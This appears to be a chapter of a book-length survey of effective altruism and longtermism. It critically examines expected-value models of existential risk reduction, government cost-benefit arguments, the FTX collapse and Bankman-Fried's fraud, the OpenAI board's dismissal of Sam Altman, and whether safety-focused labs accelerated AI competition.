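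### How a high risk shrinks the future

Thorstad starts with a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and in every century there is the same risk, *r*, that humanity dies out. To find the expected value of the future, one multiplies each century's value by the chance that humanity survives it and adds up the results:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

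The future is worth four centuries like this one if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

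(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

The gain does not depend on *r*, which cancels out. If *r* is 20 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, this century's risk falls to 18 per cent, survival is worth 5*v*, and the gain is 0.02 × 5*v*, or 0.1*v*. If *r* is 2 per cent, the same proportional cut removes only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add no more than *v*.

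Pessimism about risk gives even less support to reducing it if cuts are compared in percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 per cent a century and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent.

If ten billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century's value (0.1*v*) is still equivalent to a billion lives. But no donor can cut humanity's total risk by a tenth. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, that is worth 500,000 lives, or one for every $2,000. On these figures, AI safety does about twice as much good per dollar as malaria nets, which they assumed save a life for every $4,000, and no longer thousands or trillions of times as much.

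Thorstad looks for changes to the model that would restore the huge numbers. Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them or people will have better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the 10 per cent cut is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, the values are 50*v* and 49,950*v*, so growth mainly helps the case of people who already think the risk is low. Making every future century safer is not enough either. At 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in the risk of every century is worth about 0.56*v*, and even a 90 per cent cut is worth only 45*v*.

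Assuming that the danger will pass does make reducing risk far more valuable. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and according to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*. The same 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds 0.02 × 10,000*v*, or 200*v*, which is 2,000 times as much as before.

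The table shows what the cut is worth if the dangerous period lasts longer or leaves more risk behind.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

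The usual case for preventing extinction therefore requires the danger to end soon and almost completely. Most longtermists would probably agree that they expect this, since Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers one century and he hopes for a much safer time afterwards. But this expectation is a forecast about thousands of centuries, and the case depends on it far more than on the exact size of the risk today.

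### Will the danger pass?

Pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies can do unprecedented damage. Later technologies will presumably be more powerful, which seems to be a reason to expect more danger. Anyone who believes in a time of perils needs a reason to think that people will soon get much better at handling what they invent.

One hope is that institutions will become wiser. Sagan thought that humanity had gained power faster than wisdom, and Ord imagines it growing out of adolescence and acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much difference this would make. The largest countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as they do. It might therefore take extinction up to twenty times as seriously, but lowering the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent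 is a 2,000-fold reduction. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a system much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity is too simple, because twenty times as much concern could reduce a risk by far more than a factor of twenty if one treaty, or one good system for detecting new diseases, could remove most of it. Thorstad's stronger objection is that nobody has described in any detail how greater wisdom would make the world that safe.

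Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more precise argument in 2020 with an economic model. In it, as people get richer, they care less about buying more and have more to lose if everyone dies, so they should shift workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises and then falls towards zero, quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution.

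Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he has two doubts about it. In the model the danger comes from how much society consumes, whereas pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered diseases, which depend on what people know how to do. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for pushing asteroids away from the earth could push one towards it, so Ord himself is wary of developing one. The model also describes what a society would spend if it spent wisely, but in practice each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Aschenbrenner accepts that last point, which is a reason both for donors to step in and to doubt that the danger will end.

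Settling space would protect humanity from disasters that hit one planet, such as an asteroid strike. But natural hazards are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk, and a superintelligent machine that could take over the earth could very probably deal with a few colonists on Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but people will not live there for many millennia.

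For longtermists, the most important reason to expect existential risk to fall may be safe AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote because it raises too many further questions for one paper. Bostrom suggested that advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage existential risks. A simpler argument is that a takeover by misaligned AI is mainly a danger of the period when people first build systems more capable than themselves. If they get through that period with systems that remain safe, much of that danger may be over for good.

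Eliminating the risk from AI would not be enough on its own. Ord's estimates for all other risks add up to about 9 per cent a century. If that risk continued, surviving this century would be worth about 11*v*, far less than 10,000*v*. Safe AI systems would also have to stop people from making new plagues and whatever weapons come later. They might do this through better vaccines and detection, or through constant surveillance under one authority, which could become a permanent tyranny.

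None of these arguments shows that the danger will pass, and Thorstad thinks it probably will not. But someone who maximises expected value does not need it to be probable. If she gives a one in ten chance to the scenario in which the risk drops to 0.01 per cent after this century, and otherwise expects 20 per cent forever, the 10 per cent cut is worth about 20*v*. At one in a hundred it is worth about 2*v*. The scenario stops making much difference only when she puts its chance below about 1 in 2,000, and Thorstad's doubts do not justify ruling it out that confidently. This reply restores much of the longtermist's case, but the case then depends on a future she may think unlikely.

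### Errors in the published arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. He starts with Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives, because 10<sup>16</sup> people could live over the next billion years.

The calculation is correct for cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at some point in the whole billion years. People today mostly affect period risk, the chance that it dies out in their own century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than pessimists think it is now. If the risk stays at 20 per cent and a billion people live in each century, as in Bostrom's example, lowering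 this century's risk by one in 100 million saves 50 lives.

Bostrom could answer that he was assuming the world would be safe after the present danger. In that case he should state the assumption, because it accounts for nearly all of the 100 million lives. It also requires great care from later generations, which no generation can force on its successors. If one generation runs a 1 in 10 risk, 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

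Another error is to work out the value of reducing one danger as if there were no others. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods puts the risk of an extinction-level pandemic between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 7,000 a century. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, as they assumed, spending $250 billion to remove 1 per cent of that risk would save a year of life for $18 to $50. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending lowers the pandemic risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad compares this with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities.

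These figures combine a very high total risk with a very low risk from pandemics, and few people believe both. If one uses Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and keeps everything else the same, the cost in the strictest version falls to about $150, close to that of the health charities. So the correction removes biosecurity's astronomical advantage, but whether biosecurity is far less cost-effective than the health charities still depends on the same disputed estimates.

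The remaining complaint is that longtermists often ask how many people the earth could support, while demographers ask how many there are likely to be. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, compared with over five in 1965, and for decades the figure in most rich countries has been too low to keep the population steady. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the world average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without any catastrophe. MacAskill had used a figure of 50 million billion to illustrate how many future people there could be.

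Perhaps groups that have many children will come to make up most of the population, or technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not reverse the trend. He is right that the earth's capacity should not be treated as a forecast, but a projection over many centuries from a few decades of data is also weak evidence. A 1 per cent chance that humanity recovers and has 10<sup>14</sup> descendants adds a trillion expected lives, over 30 times the number in the projection.

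If the projection is right, encouraging people to have children could do more for future generations than preventing extinction. Digital minds would also matter more to longtermists, because their makers could design them to multiply. A future of 30 billion people is only about four times today's population, so the reasons to protect it would not be much stronger than the reasons to protect people already alive.

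### Counting only people alive now

Thorstad accepts that his model does little to challenge work whose benefits to the present generation alone justify its cost. Several people had begun to argue that the best work on AI and pandemics meets this standard. In a series of posts that began in 2021, Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, because AI systems might take over scientific research and bring about changes in a few years that would otherwise take far longer. If he is right, many people alive today will see the result, good or bad.

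The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, wrote that effective altruists were introducing the danger from AI by asking people to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000. But he cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. He thought it would be simpler to tell people under about 50 that AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and then argue about whether that was true instead of about a philosophical premise that the conclusion did not need. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise holds that reducing existential risk seems important without any grand philosophy.

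Some people who work full time on AI safety hold no longtermist views. They may doubt the total view, or care more about their contemporaries than about distant generations. For them, the work is sufficiently justified by at least a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction in their lifetimes, or at least a 0.1 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic does. This reasoning is compatible with a person-affecting view, because the victims would be people who already exist.

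A donor also needs to know what her money would achieve. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction in the near future by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 200,000 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each. This happens to match GiveWell's 2021 estimate of the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, which Thorstad uses as his benchmark. Other assumptions give very different results.

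| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Present lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points (Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI safety) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0025 points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1 points (the top of the range that researchers in the field usually give) | 8 million | $125 |

So AI safety does less than malaria nets for people now alive on the figure that Greaves and MacAskill thought cautious, and 40 times as much on the most optimistic figure. Counting years of life instead of lives favours nets, because they mostly save small children, who might live another 60 years, whereas the average person alive today has perhaps 40 left. Preventing extinction would then have to cost about a third less per life than nets to do as much good.

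Alexander made a similar calculation. He valued a one in a million chance of preventing the end of the world at 7,000 lives, which a good health charity could save for about $30 million. He did not think anyone was asking for $30 million for so small a chance. Nobody can calculate chances that small, and he expected that the money could do much better. He may be right, but the case for funding the work depends on it. Researchers can measure whether an AI safety technique works on today's models, but not how many thousandths of a percentage point it takes off the chance that everyone dies.

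### What a government should pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death to make decisions about things like road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) use that price in a six-step calculation of what the United States should spend to prevent catastrophes. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people.

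1. Over the next century they take the risk to be 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. These figures come from Ord, and together they give a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.
2. A ten-year package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion. It would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and sewage for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance.
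3. The package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives.
5. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
6. The benefit comes later than the cost. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

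The package therefore passes the test. It passes even if only the benefits to Americans already alive are counted, since they would receive about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose several of these numbers to be cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3 per cent, and a fall in risk of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

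Step 3 has the least support. Shulman and Thornley say they cannot fully defend it in the space they have. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment illustrates the claim but adds no evidence for it. If the package lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, its costs exceed its benefits, given their cautious values for everything else.

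The precautions against pandemics are easier to justify, because there has been about one pandemic as bad as Covid in the past century, so the case for them doesn't depend on believing in an unprecedented disaster. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the precautions would cost.

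It is also much easier for the package to pass a government's cost-benefit test than to compete with the best charities. If the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is cheap for a government that values a citizen's life at $7 million or more, but it is 16 times GiveWell's 2021 estimate of the cost of saving a child from malaria. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive would need to find the few parts of the package that are far cheaper per life saved than the average.

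Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should pay for every precaution that passes this test and should not go much further. If governments treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, they could justify extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care or paying for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Most voters would refuse, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists have moral reasons to respect that. They want longtermists to commit to this limit in private as well as in public, and to keep to it after governments have funded everything that passes. Otherwise people would have good reason to fear what longtermists might do with power, and both sides would lose an agreement that benefits them.

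The limit still allows spending that citizens would willingly fund. Some American agencies already count what people would pay to benefit others, for example by making buildings easier for wheelchair users to enter. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley's main example of such spending is refuges, since they would save few people now alive but might allow a small group to start again. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

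Shulman and Thornley also claim that stopping at this limit would reduce existential risk almost as much as going beyond it. They reason that much of the best work passes the ordinary test, and that further measures would have less risk left to remove. In their invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other removes only a quarter of a point. The example shows why returns fall, but not how fast they fall. If a further trillion dollars would still remove a whole percentage point of risk, their claim would be wrong.

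### Where the two cases come apart

In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more to prevent catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubted that people who care about the present and people who care about the far future would keep agreeing. He called their agreement fragile because it could end as more money goes into the work or the evidence changes. If progress in AI slowed, for instance, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave. They might also care little about preventing a future in which nobody dies but an AI system locks in bad values permanently.

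The two groups' priorities diverge as spending grows because they value the same reduction in risk differently. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million present lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, a donor who counts only present people should pay up to $400 billion for that reduction before turning to other charities. A donor who also counts 10<sup>14</sup> future people would pay up to $5,000 trillion, which is several decades of world income. Both donors fund the same projects while cheap opportunities remain. Once those run out, the first returns to funding malaria nets, or hen welfare if she counts animals too, while the second continues to fund work on extinction risk.

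Longtermists and people who care mainly about the present could also disagree about whether to slow AI down. MacAskill worried that the second group would want a safe superintelligence sooner once they noticed how much it might do for them, perhaps even ending death from old age. About 60 million people die each year. If such a system would save them all, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, and someone who counts only present people should accept it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's 2003 calculation implies that a longtermist should accept the same delay for a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

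## 2022 to 2023: FTX, the OpenAI board and the charge of unaccountable power

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a 29-year-old who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, became the second very rich donor to the cause of preventing extinction when he opened a fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Effective altruists already had influence at OpenAI, which was building some of the most advanced AI systems, and several had invested in its new rival, Anthropic. By the end of 2023 the fund no longer existed, a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and OpenAI's board had dismissed the company's chief executive and then had to take him back. Critics had complained for some time that a few wealthy people and their advisers were making decisions about everyone's future without answering to anyone, and they could now cite these events as examples.

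### From earning to give to the Future Fund

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and persuaded him to take a highly paid job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. Bankman-Fried worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and in autumn 2017 he started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, the two planned to donate half of the profits, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists, as were the first backers. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

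In 2019 Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He later told 80,000 Hours that he had given it a 20 per cent chance of any success, which made him the most optimistic person in the firm. He went ahead because the largest exchanges made billions of dollars a year, so even that chance had a high expected value. A rich person gains less and less from each extra million, but Bankman-Fried thought altruists could find good uses for at least $100 billion. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed, saying that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view.

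Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, the staff said they planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle give $1 billion. By the summer they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The largest share, $34 million, went to building up effective altruism itself. Work on preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes received $30 million, and work on AI received $20 million.

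The fund was also an experiment in giving money away quickly. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they liked. The staff checked each choice, usually within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. They did not publish a list of the people who made the choices. Bankman-Fried also spent large sums on politics. He funded a group that lobbied Congress to prepare for pandemics, and his brother was heavily involved in it. A political committee he financed spent over $10 million on a losing congressional candidate in Oregon.

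### The collapse

In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet suggested that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them because it had secretly let Alameda use their deposits. The firms filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

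The fund's whole team resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to the grantees, some of whom had started work or left jobs expecting money that would now never arrive. FTX's creditors could also try to recover money from grantees who had already been paid. Open Philanthropy raised the standard for new grants, and work on extinction risk again depended mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

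The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were all projects of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that the pair had repaid $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and would split up so that each project could have its own board. The Charity Commission, the British regulator, examined the British charity. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently once FTX failed, but that earlier controls had been weak. One trustee was also chief executive of FTX's foundation and another advised its fund, and it was not always clear whom they were acting for. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose such conflicts. The regulator found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

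### Whether the ideas contributed

Ten months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a double-or-nothing game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. After ten rounds there is a 0.12 per cent chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88 per cent chance of none. The expected number of Earths is 1.22, so someone who simply maximises expected value should play on. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried first asked whether a second Earth would really double the value, then accepted the game. When Cowen said that it would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude reckless. At the sentencing, the judge described Bankman-Fried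 as a man "willing to flip a coin" over life on earth, according to a court reporter's post that Cowen quotes in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

Bankman-Fried's taste for gambling does not explain why he used other people's money, but Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and was at times his girlfriend, gave more direct evidence at his trial. *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023) reports her testimony that he was a utilitarian who did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted that outlook. She said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecution, so she had a reason to blame his influence, but her account fits what he had said in public about morality.

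MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried had not lived by the morals of effective altruism, Semafor reported in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. The movement's best-known books support MacAskill's reply. *What We Owe the Future* warns that calculations that justify harming people for good consequences are almost never right in practice, and *The Precipice* tells readers to act with integrity however much is at stake.

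Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky had doubted that such advice was enough. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximising one thing means sacrificing everything else to it, which is dangerous unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. He added that effective altruists cannot define or measure the good they want to maximise. He imagined that 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory required honesty and 20 per cent thought it did not. The community would then be unusually deceitful, and everyone else would have less reason to be honest. He believed that most effective altruists avoided the problem because they were moderate people with mixed values, not because of the ideas themselves.

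One commenter answered that effective altruists already feel strong pressure to be moderate, because they want people to like them and grew up with ordinary morality. Uncertainty about what is good should also lead a careful maximiser to hedge. But that uncertainty protects only people who doubt their own judgment. If the sole reason not to commit fraud is that it usually turns out badly, a very confident person can decide that his case is an exception. A firm rule against fraud would stop him, but the definition of effective altruism only permits such a rule and does not require it.

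Bankman-Fried's argument about risk was also poor by its own standards. Suppose that other donors will give $10 billion to the same causes, and that returns are logarithmic, as Greaves and Tarsney assumed for work on existential risk. If he keeps his $10 billion to donate, the causes get $20 billion. If he bets it double or nothing on a coin flip, they get either $30 billion or $10 billion, which is only as good as a certain $17.3 billion, so he should refuse the bet. He also ignored the harm that failure would do to customers, grantees and the movement's reputation.

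The philosophy may have had little to do with the crime. Many financiers have stolen from customers without any theory of ethics, and a few days after the bankruptcy Bankman-Fried agreed, in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, that his talk of ethics had largely been a front. Nobody can tell whether he would have been honest without his view of risk, but the evidence supports the limited conclusion that it made enormous gambles look admirable, to him and to people who praised him for it, and gave him no firm reason to stop when they went wrong.

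### Earlier warnings

In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried at the firm's office in Berkeley. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out if he resigned. He refused, and they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. They said he was dishonest, had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner after agreeing to share ownership, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said MacAskill had basically taken Bankman-Fried's side. MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while an investigation was under way. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective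 Altruism in 2019, but MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked him in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

None of those who gave these warnings said they had alleged a specific crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the work, added that trial witnesses said only Bankman-Fried and three colleagues had known. Effective Ventures did not publish the full findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

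Leaders who did not know about Bankman-Fried's fraud could still have been careless in trusting him. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, made this complaint in a statement quoted in *We need an independent investigation*. She said that some leaders had had warning signs about him, that nobody had dealt with the mistakes, and that an outside investigator should report on them publicly. Professional investors also missed the fraud, which partly excuses the leaders, but most investors had not heard from the colleagues who walked out, and they were not presenting him to students as a moral example. His fund also gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, so the people best placed to question him had a lot to lose.

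### Shaping AI from inside the companies

Fear of extinction had helped to create some of the companies building advanced AI. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Musk that people would almost certainly build AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In December they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory founded to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely.

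Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explained why the funder was giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than about what the money would buy. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on safety. It also expected useful discussions, because the two organisations had started from different assumptions. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to be kept secret. OpenAI had since published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

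Open Philanthropy saw only OpenAI and DeepMind as clearly suitable partners, largely on the advice of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, but readers still had to trust a judgment that depended partly on the recipient's staff. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) objected that if OpenAI did not much need the money, it must be getting an endorsement of its work as good for safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

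There is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online exchange, a defender of the grant says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a board member's influence is hard to show.

Around the end of 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei has said that it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's. Anthropic planned to build leading AI models, study their dangers and press rivals to match its precautions. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next, of $580 million, with $500 million from FTX. The bankruptcy administrators later sold that stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay FTX's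 creditors. By 2026 the shares of Anthropic's founders and other early backers were worth a huge fortune. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, became Anthropic's president, and 80,000 Hours notes that this gives him a conflict of interest.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had set up a profit-making company in 2019 to attract investment, and Microsoft had since put in billions of dollars. The non-profit's board still controlled the company and had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to the investors. In November 2023 the board's six members were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of the British Effective Ventures charity.

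On 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Within three days Microsoft had offered both men jobs, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

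Many commentators blamed effective altruism. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, called it the "religion" of the board members and said they had put the benefits of AI at risk. The suspicion had some basis. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, and employees complained in their letter that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, as the press reported at the time and Sutskever later confirmed in testimony.

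But Toner and McCauley alone could not have outvoted the others, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page document accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review.

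People connected with effective altruism helped to dismiss Altman, but the documented reasons concern his honesty with the board, which would matter to directors of any philosophy. Safety was relevant because a board cannot supervise a dangerous technology if it cannot trust what it is told. The episode also damaged the strategy of working inside AI companies. The directors had full legal authority over OpenAI, yet Altman returned within five days because the employees and the main investor wanted him back. Toner and McCauley wrote the following May that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits.

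### Did the strategy speed up the race?

A more basic objection is that people who feared AI brought the danger closer. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders who took the risk of extinction seriously, and together the companies sped up the competition. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing an opponent, but DeepMind's founders did approach Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to rush out a rival chatbot.

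The objection applies less clearly to Open Philanthropy's grant. OpenAI was over a year old by then, and the defender in the online exchange saw effectively no chance that it would have failed to start without the money. He thought it would probably have sought investors sooner. A critic replied that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn when each ball costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being a breakthrough. OpenAI has said that its non-profit raised about $135 million in donations, so the grant was over a fifth of the total. On the critic's invented odds, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 74 per cent with $135 million and 65 per cent with the $105 million that remains without the grant. That is a real difference, but it disappears if other donors would have filled the gap, and OpenAI's founders had pledged up to $1 billion.

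Anthropic's defenders argue that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. The argument depends on how much an extra competitor makes everyone rush. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds such AI first, and a careful company has a 5 per cent chance. If a careful company enters and has a 30 per cent chance of being first, the total risk falls from 10 to 8.5 per cent. If the added competition raises each company's risk by a tenth, the total is 9.35 per cent, so entering still reduces the risk. If it raises each company's risk by a fifth, the total is 10.2 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

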